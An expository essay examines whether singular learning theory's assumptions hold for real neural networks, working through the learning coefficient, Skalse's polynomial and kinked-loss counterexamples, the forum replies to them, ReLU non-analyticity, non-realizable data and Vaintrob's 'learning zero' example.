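# Do the assumptions of singular learning theory hold for real neural networks?

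## What does singular learning theory prove, and under which assumptions?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s. It describes how Bayesian learning behaves, as data accumulate, in models where many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. They are functions with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a large network has a vast number of settings that fit its training data equally well. Watanabe's theorems use a number, the learning coefficient λ, to describe the geometry of those settings, and show that λ governs both the probability a Bayesian model gives to its data and the accuracy of its predictions on new data.

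Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have a particular reason to want such a number. Two networks can fit the same training data by different internal mechanisms and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers at Timaeus infer the internal structure of networks from quantities that SLT defines. Their working hypothesis, stated in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), is that this structure is reflected in the Bayesian posterior near the trained weights. The dispute is over how much the theorems support such inferences, since Watanabe proved them for an ideal Bayesian learner with unlimited data. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that a preference for low λ does not by itself explain why networks learn simple functions.

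### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model assigns a probability distribution p(x|w) over possible observations x to each parameter setting w in a d-dimensional space W. A prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over the settings before any data are seen. The data are n observations from a true distribution q. The population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over q, and the empirical loss Lₙ(w) is its average over the n observations. The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), where w₀ is a setting with the lowest population loss, so K(w) is zero at the best settings and positive elsewhere. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, which is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)).

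Classical theory covers regular models, in which different parameter settings give different distributions and the loss curves upwards in every direction from a single best point. One redundant neuron breaks both conditions. Suppose a hidden neuron adds a·tanh(bx) to the output of a network that already fits the truth without it. The best settings are then those where the neuron contributes nothing, which happens when either a or b is zero, whatever the value of the other. These settings form two crossing lines, and near the crossing the excess loss behaves like a²b². The same thing happens between layers. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example in which all of a layer's weights on one of its inputs are zero, so the weights in the previous layer that produce that input can take any values without changing the network's output.

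### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the settings whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The whole number m is the multiplicity, and it sets the logarithmic correction.

Two losses with a single parameter show what λ measures. If K = w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Cutting ε sixteenfold shrinks the interval fourfold in the first case and only twofold in the second. A smaller λ therefore means that the set of near-optimal values shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

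In a regular model, λ is always d/2, half the number of parameters, and m is 1. The redundant neuron has two weights, so λ would be 1 if it were regular, but its loss a²b² gives λ = 1/2, the same as a regular model with one weight, and m = 2. More generally, Watanabe (2024) states in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that λ is below d/2 when, at some best setting where the prior is positive, the loss is flat to second order in some direction. The condition on the prior excludes Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice in statistics, which is zero at the singular points and makes λ at least d/2.

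### Free energy and generalisation

The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and its prior together give to the data, so lower is better. The central theorem, in the form that Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, uses, is

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded as n grows.

A rough argument shows where λ comes from. Apart from the factor exp(−nLₙ(w₀)), the probability of the data is roughly the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. Only settings with K below about 1/n contribute much to the integral. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives the second and third terms. The hard part of the proof is showing that the randomness of the data does not change these terms.

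For a regular model the formula reduces to the classical penalty of (d/2) log n, the basis of the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians use to compare models. For a singular model the penalty can be much smaller. With a million observations, and ignoring the bounded term, the penalty for the redundant neuron's two weights is 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 under the singular formula, compared with 13.8 under the classical one.

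The second result concerns prediction. If the learner predicts by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior, the expected generalisation error is λ/n to leading order, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this prediction from the truth. If no setting matches the truth, the remaining mismatch is added to this error. The result describes an average over many networks and does not automatically apply to one trained network. Even for averaged predictions, the formula holds only for the ordinary posterior. If one sharpens or flattens the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power, the error also depends on a second quantity, which Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation.

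Alignment researchers rely most on a local version of the free energy formula. Each region of parameter space has its own free energy, with its own best loss and its own λ, and the posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. Between two regions of equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the smaller λ. When the losses differ, the trade-off between loss and λ depends on n. If solution A has a loss 0.001 higher per observation than solution B, but a λ smaller by 5, the posterior favours A up to about 54,500 observations and B beyond that. Watanabe describes such jumps as phase transitions. Because they happen at a finite n, the terms left out of this calculation can move the crossing point.

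### The assumptions

The proof needs five assumptions. Troiani and Murfet (2026) state the technical conditions exactly in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*.

1. The excess loss K is an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) on a compact, that is closed and bounded, parameter set. Strictly, the log-likelihood ratio log p(x|w₀)/p(x|w) has to be analytic in w. This lets Watanabe apply Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which supplies new coordinates u in which K is a plain product of even powers. Compactness ensures that finitely many patches of such coordinates are enough.

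2. Some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, an assumption known as realizability, or else a weaker substitute holds, called relatively finite variance. Either one keeps the noise in the data from swamping the excess loss close to the best settings, where K itself is almost zero.

3. The observations are independent draws from the same distribution. The central limit theorem then controls the gap between Lₙ and L, which is of order 1/√n.

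4. The number of observations goes to infinity while the model stays fixed. Only then does λ log n stand out from the bounded term. That term is bounded as n grows, but the theorem puts no limit on how large it becomes as one adds parameters.

5. The learner is Bayesian. Free energy and averaged prediction are both integrals over all settings at once, so the path of an optimiser plays no part in the proof. Networks in practice learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in small steps on random batches of data. That SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours is, in the words of Wang and Murfet, "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

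The proof relies most on the first assumption, which also gives a way to compute λ. In the new coordinates, K is a product of factors u_j^(2k_j), and the volume element is, up to a positive factor, a product of factors |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that attain this minimum. The loss a²b² is already in this form, with both ratios equal to 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Smoothness alone is not enough. The function exp(−1/w²) has derivatives of every order, but the interval on which it stays below ε has length 2/√(log 1/ε), which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, so no positive λ exists. Among common activation functions, tanh is analytic, but ReLU, max(0, x), is not, because it has a kink at zero.

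These conditions are sufficient, but Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that many of the results do not require them. If a network violates one of the conditions, the proof does not apply, but the conclusion may still hold and has to be checked case by case.

### The local learning coefficient and its estimate

The theorem's λ is defined for a whole model, a true distribution and a prior. To describe a single trained network, Lau and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient (LLC). For a parameter setting ŵ that is a local minimum of the population loss, they apply the volume law inside a small ball around ŵ in which no setting has lower loss. The exponent is the LLC at ŵ. Unlike several older measures of the flatness of a minimum, the LLC does not change under a smooth and smoothly invertible change of coordinates. This invariance holds only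 in the limit as ε goes to zero, because the volume at any given ε depends on the coordinates.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. The estimate, λ-hat, comes from random sampling instead. A sampler starts at the trained point ŵ and wanders through nearby settings, with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − ŵ|²). The second term in the exponent is a leash that keeps it close to ŵ. The estimate is

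λ-hat = nβ (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(ŵ)), with β = 1/log n.

If the volume near ŵ grows like ε^λ, then the average excess loss under a density proportional to exp(−nβK) is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. This gives the correct values of 1/2 for K = w² and 1/4 for K = w⁴. The factor β flattens the posterior. With a million observations, nβ is about 72,000, so the posterior is roughly as concentrated as it would be with 72,000 observations and no flattening.

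The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe, who proved in 2012 that the average of nLₙ at this setting matches the free energy in its two leading terms. However, the random error in the estimate of λ generally shrinks only like 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand observations to a million reduces it by a factor of about 1.4. λ-hat also differs from the quantity in the theorem in two ways. The theorem refers to the true optimum, but in practice ŵ is found from the same data used for the estimate; Lau and colleagues acknowledged this double use but saw no harm from it in their experiments. They also replaced the sharp edge of the ball with the leash, and in their 2023 paper they only conjectured that both versions have the same coefficient.

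### Two idealisations that are easy to confuse

Arguments about λ-hat often conflate two simplifications. One is to replace the empirical loss Lₙ with the population loss L, which removes the randomness of the data. The other is to let n go to infinity. Lₙ approaches L as n grows, but each simplification can be made without the other. Wang and Murfet define their quantities with an "annealed" posterior, proportional to exp(−nβL(w))φ(w), which uses the population loss but keeps n finite, and n still affects how tightly the distribution concentrates. Watanabe's free energy theorem keeps the randomness of the data and sends n to infinity.

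A small calculation shows how much the second step alone can matter. Let K = w⁴ + 0.001w². The quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so λ = 1/2. Suppose we know the population loss exactly and sample perfectly, with no localizing penalty. When n is one million, λ-hat is about 0.29, because the w⁴ term still dominates at the scale the estimate measures. When n is one billion, λ-hat is about 0.49. The first figure is about two fifths too low as an estimate of λ, but it correctly describes how the loss rises at the scale that a million observations can resolve.

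Multiplicity causes a similar delay. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) distinguishes the limiting coefficient from the value that a sampler targets at finite temperature (finite nβ). It notes that for a toy model with m = 2, the approach to the limit is logarithmically slow and depends on the width of the localising term. The redundant neuron also has m = 2. For K = a²b² on a square with sides from −1 to 1, the volume is exactly 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε). The slope of log volume against log ε is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸, while the true λ is 0.5.

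## Do Skalse's two counterexamples show that the theory fails for neural networks?

Watanabe's theorems hold for any model that meets their conditions, whether or not it is a neural network. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Skalse (2023) uses this generality to argue that the theorems do not explain why neural networks generalise. Skalse gives two small counterexamples. The first is a family of polynomials that meets the conditions but, Skalse argues, is biased towards complicated functions over simple ones. The second is a loss with a kink, for which the posterior does not concentrate at the most singular point. Skalse disputes the significance of the theorems for deep learning but does not dispute the theorems themselves.

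Skalse's post starts by asking why a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, recognises new digits well. The same network could also fit the training images together with randomly labelled test images, so it can express many functions that fit the training data but fail on new images. Something must make it prefer functions that generalise, and this preference is its inductive bias. Skalse contrasts the network with a polynomial of degree 500,000, which one would expect to generalise badly. A commenter objected that in many polynomial regression tasks, accuracy also keeps improving as one adds higher powers beyond the point of perfect fit. This weakens the contrast but doesn't explain why networks generalise well.

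Jesse Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023) uses SLT to argue that complex singularities lead to fewer effective parameters, that fewer effective parameters lead to simpler functions, and that simpler functions generalise better. Skalse's polynomials are meant to show that fewer effective parameters need not lead to simpler functions.

### A polynomial that satisfies the assumptions

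Skalse's learning machine has 15 parameters and computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training set is the single point x = 1, y = 1. Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it, and the constant is the more natural guess. According to Skalse, x⁴ nevertheless has the lower λ, because one can change more of the parameters around it without changing the function. (The first version of the post had the parameters in the opposite order, which favoured the constant. Skalse reversed them after a commenter noticed.)

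A calculation contradicts the claim about λ. With Gaussian noise, the excess loss is half the mean squared difference between f and the target. If the inputs take at least five distinct values, the loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients share no parameters, so their contributions to λ add. A coefficient with target 0 contributes 1/2 however many factors it has, just as a²b² did for the redundant neuron. A coefficient with target 1 also contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. Only the multiplicity m differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. This favours x⁴, but by a factor that grows like (log n)⁴ and not like a power of n.

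With Skalse's single data point, even that difference disappears. The loss then depends only on f(1), and θ₁ enters f(1) by itself, so the perfect fits form a smooth surface with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere. There is still a preference between the two functions, but it comes from the bounded term of the free energy, which depends on the prior. If every weight is uniform between −1 and 1, a product of five weights is smaller than 0.01 in absolute value about 51% of the time, and a single weight only 1% of the time. Random weights therefore tend to give a tiny constant term, and a single observation does little to change this.

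A small change to the machine repairs the argument about λ. Replace the products by powers:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵.

A coefficient θᵏ with target 0 adds θ²ᵏ to the loss and contributes 1/(2k) to λ. With five or more distinct inputs, λ for the target x⁴ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/10, or about 1.14. For the constant target 1, the last term is 1/2 instead of 1/10, so λ is about 1.54. The model is analytic and can match either target exactly. So the simpler function can have the higher λ even in a model that satisfies Watanabe's assumptions.

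The value 1.14 applies when x⁴ generated the data, and 1.54 applies when the constant did. By the λ/n formula, the machine needs about 35% more observations to learn the constant than to learn x⁴ to the same accuracy. If the data come from the constant, the posterior still concentrates on it, because the loss of x⁴ grows in proportion to n. Skalse accepts that enough data would rule out the bad functions, but says that classical learning theory already explains this, and that the mystery concerns small amounts of data.

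Another comment in the thread explained that λ measures how much further one has to narrow down the weights to improve an already good fit. Apart from logarithmic corrections, halving the permitted excess loss takes λ more bits to specify the weights. The comment was correcting the common picture of λ as the size of a region, whose prior volume affects only the bounded term. The definition of λ does not refer to how simple a person would judge the function to be.

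### What the replies conceded

Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians applying SLT to deep learning, granted that such machines can exist and that λ is not an absolute measure of a function's complexity. Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, when the classical penalty suggests that it should not. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people give them. Murfet thought that SLT comes close to settling the first question, subject to doubts about unlimited data, the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD, and conditions such as relatively finite variance. Murfet judged the known results "far from resolving" the second. Those results were formulas for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work by Miki Aoyagi on deep linear networks.

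This was almost exactly Skalse's complaint, and Skalse replied, "I could not have described it better myself!" Murfet also agreed that Skalse's criticism of how advocates had presented SLT was fair. People at a meeting in Berkeley had come away believing that SLT had solved the second question.

Murfet still defended SLT as a reduction of the problem. For a single network drawn from the posterior, the expected error is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is approximately the best achievable loss and ν is the singular fluctuation. The second question then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are all low for networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduces the problem but thought it more promising to study the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights.

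Replying in the thread, Hoogland suspected that the polynomial is a special case because its symmetries are generic. For example, doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ leaves f unchanged at any point in parameter space. Networks also have local symmetries, which exist only at some parameter settings. Hoogland's example is a ReLU network that computes a function of one variable made of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along the line as far as the next joint without changing the function. A function with fewer bends leaves more joints free to slide, so in this example simpler functions have more degenerate parameters.

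This is a good reason to expect networks to behave better than the polynomial, but it does not make the general claim true. The version with powers has no continuous symmetries. Its low λ comes entirely from local flatness at θ = 0, and it still ranks the functions in the wrong order. Hoogland also conjectured that the values of λ in two model classes should agree up to a bounded correction, as program lengths do when the programming language changes. Skalse pointed out that this is trivially true, since λ has a maximum and a minimum within each class. Hoogland agreed and instead expressed a looser hope that most details of an architecture do not matter.

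Skalse wrote that SLT "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected. He is right that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map, and the polynomial example works only because of this dependence, so Skalse's sentence is wrong as written. But the argument needs only a weaker claim. The theorems hold for every map that meets the conditions, so we cannot tell from them alone which maps give low λ to the functions we care about.

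A commenter gave at least a partial answer for neural networks, using the example of a network with four hidden neurons that learns from data generated by a network with three. The spare neuron can be switched off in several ways, which lowers λ, whereas a true function that needs all four neurons leaves no such freedom. Wide networks therefore learn the functions of narrower networks more easily than functions that need their full width. Skalse replied that this assumes that the bias of networks matches the world. The commenter saw it as an assumption about the world alone, namely that small networks describe it well. Either way, it is an extra premise that does not follow from Watanabe's theorems.

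Skalse's own explanation needs a similar premise. Skalse holds that a network's parameter-function map gives exponentially more weight settings to functions of low Kolmogorov complexity (those that a short program can compute), and that SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the training data. Another commenter pointed out that for any map with a short description, a function of complexity K can occupy at most about 2⁻ᴷ of parameter space. Polynomial fits obey this bound too. The bound keeps complex functions from taking up much room but does not guarantee simple ones much room, so networks would have to differ from polynomials in how much room they give simple functions.

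By the end of the exchange, Skalse called the polynomial "definitely pathological" and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Murfet saw SLT's value in studying phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse also expected it to help there. They still disagreed mainly about which quantity to study next. The first counterexample, once repaired, shows that low λ does not always imply a simple function, but it is not evidence that the inference fails for neural networks.

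### A crossing without a flat spot

The second counterexample concerns a different idea, that if the posterior concentrates on the most singular points, one might understand a network's possible behaviours by studying a finite number of them. Skalse considers two parameters x and y with loss min(|x|, |y|). The loss is zero along both axes, and the most singular point is the origin, where they cross. But a random walk in this landscape spends most of its time along the axes, away from the origin.

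The analytic loss x²y² has the same perfect settings. The table compares the two losses, using a uniform prior on the square where x and y each range from −1 to 1 and a posterior proportional to exp(−n × loss). It gives the share of the posterior outside the central box where |x| and |y| are both below 0.1.

| n | Loss min(\|x\|, \|y\|) | Loss x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 90% | 82% |
| 10⁶ | 90% | 58% |
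| 10⁹ | 90% | 41% |
| 10¹² | 90% | 31% |
| 10³⁹ | 90% | 10% |

Skalse is right about the kinked loss, where the box around the centre contains a tenth of the length of the arms and, once n is large, a tenth of the probability. For x²y², the posterior does eventually concentrate at the centre, but at a million observations most of it is still outside the box, and the share outside falls to 10% only near n = 10³⁹.

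The difference arises because an analytic function that is never negative and is zero on both axes must have x²y² as a factor. The walls of the valley along each axis therefore become less steep towards the centre, so more parameter settings there have nearly zero loss. A kinked loss need not flatten in this way. For example, the walls of min(|x|, |y|) are equally steep all the way in, except at the point where the valleys meet.

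The centre has such a weak advantage for x²y² because λ is 1/2 both at the crossing and along the arms. Only m differs, so the advantage grows like log n. When λ is lower at the centre, the advantage grows like a power of n. For example, the loss x²y²(x − y)² has three valleys that meet at a point. λ is 1/3 at that point and 1/2 along the valleys, so the advantage grows like n^(1/6). Up to a constant factor, that is 10 at a million observations and 100 at 10¹². A difference of 1/2 in λ would give a factor of 1,000 at a million. The claim that singular points dominate is therefore much safer for solutions whose λ differs clearly than for crossings like these. Murfet regarded it as an empirical question whether such asymptotic formulas are valid at realistic n.

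For the redundant neuron a·tanh(bx), every point on the cross computes the same function, so the posterior's position on the cross doesn't affect the predictions. The position does matter for inferring a network's internal structure from the geometry around its weights.

### How much depends on ReLU

Hoogland wrote in a post that ReLU not being analytic "seems unimportant", since one can use a smooth activation function instead. The objection does not arise for networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, because GELU is analytic. One reader of the post was less sure about the substitution, because smooth functions may make λ harder to compute and they lose a useful symmetry. With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output.

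Skalse was not much worried by ReLU on its own, because analytic functions can approximate it. The problem arises when the approximation is combined with unlimited data. For example, the analytic function √(x² + δ²) − δ differs from |x| by at most δ. For the loss |x|, the interval of values with loss below ε has length 2ε, so λ = 1. For the smooth version, the length is 2√(ε² + 2εδ), so λ = 1/2 for every positive δ. Yet the two losses give nearly the same posterior while n is far below 1/δ. Approximation therefore justifies using an analytic model at a given n, but the λ of that model need not equal the λ of the non-smooth one.

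A kink in the activation function does not necessarily cause a harmful kink in the loss. If we replace the redundant tanh neuron with a·ReLU(bx) and the inputs are symmetric about zero, the mean squared output is exactly a²b² times a constant, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 as before. Skalse did not give an example of a ReLU network with a loss like min(|x|, |y|).

ReLU can even reduce the free-energy penalty for spare neurons. With a bias, the neuron computes a·ReLU(bx + c), which is zero for every input x between −1 and 1 whenever c is below −|b|. If b and c are uniform between −1 and 1, this region takes up a quarter of the prior. The spare neuron therefore adds at most log 4, about 1.4, to the free energy, however large n becomes, whereas the penalty for the spare tanh neuron keeps growing with n. An analytic loss cannot have such a region, because an analytic function that is zero throughout a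 small region is zero everywhere.

Upper bounds of this sort on the free energy require much less than Watanabe's full theorem. The probability of the data is an integral of positive quantities, so leaving out any inconvenient part of parameter space gives a lower bound on that probability, and therefore an upper bound on the free energy. In 2023 Shuya Nagayasu and Sumio Watanabe proved such a bound for deep ReLU networks with more layers than the true function requires, and the extra layers do not increase it. So for a Bayesian learner, SLT's central reassurance still holds despite the kink, and a model can be much larger than necessary without a matching penalty.

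One can say more when the inputs take only finitely many values, as pixels in digital images do. Each setting of the weights determines which neurons are on or off for each input, and these patterns divide parameter space into finitely many cells. Inside each cell, the network's output is a polynomial in the weights. One can then apply the resolution of singularities cell by cell and add up the volumes, so the volume law still holds. However, the extra flatness at crossings can disappear. For example, the loss min(|x|, |y|) is linear in each of its cells and has λ = 1 and m = 1 both at the centre and along the arms.

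Exact results for ReLU are scarcer. In 2025, Aoyagi studied the learning coefficients of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound covers deep networks, but it is only an upper bound on the free energy, so it neither gives the exact λ or m nor shows that the posterior concentrates at the most singular solutions. Reading a deep ReLU network's structure from its singularities would require that concentration, which fails in Skalse's second example.

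## What happens when no setting of the weights matches the truth exactly and the data are limited?

A language model satisfies realizability only if some setting of its weights gives the correct probability for every possible next word after every possible passage. Those probabilities depend on what millions of writers know and intend, and we have no reason to expect a formula with finitely many weights to reproduce them exactly. Larger language models also reach lower loss than smaller ones on the same text, which could not happen if the smaller ones already matched the truth. Photographs raise the same difficulty because their distribution depends on cameras, lighting and what people choose to photograph.

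### What can replace an exact match

Watanabe's proof uses realizability to control noise. Let f(x) = log p(x|w₀)/p(x|w), whose average is the excess loss K. If p(x|w₀) is the true distribution, the average of exp(−f) is exactly 1, so K is also the average of exp(−f) − 1 + f. For small f, this is about half the average of f², so the variance of f is at most about 2K. Over n observations, the excess loss adds up to nK with a random error of at most about √(2nK), which is small relative to nK once nK is large.

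This conclusion also holds without an exact match if f has relatively finite variance, meaning that its variance is at most some constant times K. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and the models are normal distributions with mean w and variance 1. No model matches the truth, because they all have the wrong variance. But K = w²/2 and the variance of f is 2w², which is 4K, so the condition holds and the theorems describe how the posterior concentrates at w = 0, the best model available.

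The condition fails when two different distributions are tied as the best approximation to the truth. Let the truth be N(0, 1) and allow only the models N(w, 1) with |w| between 1 and 2. Then w = 1 and w = −1 are equally good and better than any other choice. Their log-likelihoods differ by 2x for an observation x, so over the whole sample they differ by twice the sum of the data. The size of this difference is typically about 2√n, which is 2,000 at a million observations. Here λ is 1, because the loss rises linearly from each of the two best points, so λ log n is only 13.8. In nearly every data set, the posterior concentrates almost entirely on the side with the same sign as the sample mean.

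Nagayasu and Watanabe proved that in the general case where the best distribution is not unique, both the free energy and the generalisation loss acquire terms that the usual formulas lack. We can work these terms out by hand in this example. The learner adopts whichever model fits the data better, which lowers the average free energy by about 0.8√n relative to nL(w₀). The average loss on the next observation equals the increase in average free energy from n to n + 1, so the new term lowers it by about 0.4/√n. This reduction comes from the rare data sets with a near tie, where the learner mixes the two models and the mixture is closer to the truth than either. At a million observations, the new term is 400 times as large as λ/n.

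Exact ties of this kind are unlikely in a neural network. Swapping two neurons does give a tie, but it is harmless because both settings compute the same function. Near ties are more worrying. In the earlier example of solutions A and B, the posterior switches to B at about 54,500 observations, where B's total advantage in loss is about 55. The random error in that advantage is only about 10 if B matches the truth, but about 117 if neither solution does and their log-likelihoods differ by 0.5 in a typical observation. In the second case, the switch can come at very different sample sizes in different data sets.

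### Singularities that are only approximate

An imperfect match can also change λ. If the truth contains a small extra component, 0.001·tanh(x), which the rest of the network cannot supply, the best setting for the redundant neuron a·tanh(bx) becomes a = 0.001 and b = 1, or the same with both signs reversed. The loss curves upwards in every direction there, so the singularity disappears and λ rises from 1/2 to 1, even though the truth has hardly changed.

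The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, among all possible loss functions, those with a non-trivial singularity form a set of measure zero, so almost any small change to the loss removes the singularity. The architecture guarantees that some degeneracy survives, but Vaintrob considers this small compared with the effects people measure. If a researcher finds the singularities of an idealised loss, the theorems guarantee nothing about the true loss unless the two losses are exactly equal.

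The idealised loss can still be useful despite this. In the example above, switching the neuron off raises the loss by only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per observation if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Until there are millions of observations, the posterior is close to the one for the exact singularity, and λ = 1/2 is a better guide than the true value of 1. Vaintrob accepts that the worst case, in which the theory needs exponentially many observations, often does not occur in practice. The objection to SLT therefore rests on two cases in which, Vaintrob argues, no singular approximation works at any relevant scale.

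One example is the factorisation of a matrix M into a product of two trainable matrices, as in low-rank methods for adapting large networks. How hard M is to fit depends on its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. If some of these are exactly zero, SLT gives a definite prediction, valid once n is well above the inverse square of the smallest non-zero singular value. The weight matrices of trained networks have no clear gap between zero and non-zero singular values. Most of the values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, neighbouring values around the thousandth differ by about 0.04%, so any cutoff between "zero" and "non-zero" is arbitrary. Vaintrob reports in a post that replacing the small values by zero gives the wrong free energy even to first order, including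 the wrong power law. Vaintrob omits most of the derivation and concedes that factorising one matrix may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in a whole network.

The other case is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed p. Physicists have analysed it with mean-field theory, which describes a network of many neurons through the statistical distribution of a single neuron's weights. They predicted, and confirmed by experiment, that each neuron's incoming weights are a random draw from one fixed distribution, and that the sum over many neurons gives approximately the right answer. The free energy is then, to first order, a fixed amount per neuron. Vaintrob notes that this amount, an integral over the distribution, is irrational, whereas λ is always a ratio of whole numbers. The mean-field description holds while n is below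 some exponential of the number of neurons. Watanabe's theorem can still be true for larger n, but nobody will ever train a network on that much data.

Of the two cases I would give modular addition more weight, because experiments support it and a reader can check the reasoning.

### Learning the zero function

Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* dismisses the infinite-data limit as uninteresting. Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, asks how much data is needed to approach that limit, using an example that meets the theory's other assumptions. The network has one input, one output, 128 hidden neurons and no biases. It computes the sum of a_h·tanh(b_h x) over the hidden neurons, which gives it 256 parameters. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the function to learn is zero, which the network can match exactly.

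Any reasonable function of such an input can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. The loss is then proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, and each polynomial is a separate mode of error. For tanh networks the high modes are extremely weak. When the first-layer weights lie between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of the k-th polynomial falls roughly like exp(−π√k). The point iπ/2 in the complex plane, where tanh becomes infinite, sets this rate. Only odd modes occur, because tanh is an odd function.

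A mode has almost no effect on the posterior while n is well below the inverse of its squared coefficient. At a million observations, only about ten modes matter, all of them odd. Each can add at most about 1/2 to λ-hat, so λ-hat is at most about 5. Vaintrob believed the true λ was 64, half the width. By the same estimate, λ-hat could not reach 64 until n was around 10²².

The number of modes that matter grows like (log n)², so Vaintrob conjectured that λ-hat does too, and that the free energy grows like (log n)³ instead of the theorem's log n. A sampling experiment agreed with the (log n)² growth. Vaintrob computed the population loss by numerical integration, so the experiment had no noise from a finite data set, and n affected only the sampler's temperature. The post acknowledges that sampling at low temperature is unreliable, and the (log n)² law remains a conjecture.

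### The true λ is about 5.65

Benjamin Gerraty, a PhD candidate at the University of Melbourne who works on SLT, pointed out in a comment that the true λ is far below 64. Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. For one input, one output and H hidden neurons, Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact formula

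λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2), where k is the whole part of √H.

For H = 1, this gives λ = 1/2, the same value as for the redundant neuron. For H = 128, k is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65.

Vaintrob's figure came from setting all the output weights a_h to zero, which leaves the 128 first-layer weights b_h free and shows that λ is at most 64. The loss is much flatter where the first-layer weights are also small. There, tanh(bx) is close to bx − b³x³/3 + …, so all the neurons compute nearly the same function. The output depends mainly on the sum of the a_h b_h, much more weakly on the sum of the a_h b_h³, and so on. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same structure in an example with three tanh neurons. A change of coordinates there turns successive combinations of output weights into terms with rising powers of one first-layer weight.

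The correction removes most of the gap the example was meant to show. The ceiling of about 5 at a million observations is now close to the limiting value, and the mode count rules out the limit only below about three million observations. Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remained, because the free energy still satisfies a much lower bound than the theorem's until n is large. Repeating the estimate for a general width H, with λ ≈ √H/2, gives a threshold of about exp(4.4 H^(1/4)). This still grows faster than any power of the width, but far more slowly than the original threshold of about exp(4.4 H^(1/2)).

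A different calculation gives Vaintrob's conclusion firmer support. The value 5.65 comes from settings in which the first-layer weights are about n^(−1/46). Its derivation keeps only the leading power of those weights in each term, which is accurate only when the weights are small. However, n^(−1/46) is 0.74 at a million observations and falls to 0.1 only at n = 10⁴⁶. λ-hat may well come close to 5.65 at a much smaller n, but the geometry of the singularity would not be the reason.

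Gerraty also disputed the post's claim that the choice of analytic activation function affects only the details. The counterexample was a linear network with one input and one output, which computes x times the sum of the a_h b_h. The function depends only on that sum, so λ is 1/2 at any width, and the amount of data needed to reach the limit need not grow with the width. Gerraty cited similar results for linear networks followed by a softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, and for some ReLU networks. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that λ is also low for activation functions whose Taylor series has many missing terms. Analyticity alone therefore does not imply the slow approach to the limit, which is a property of tanh and similar functions.

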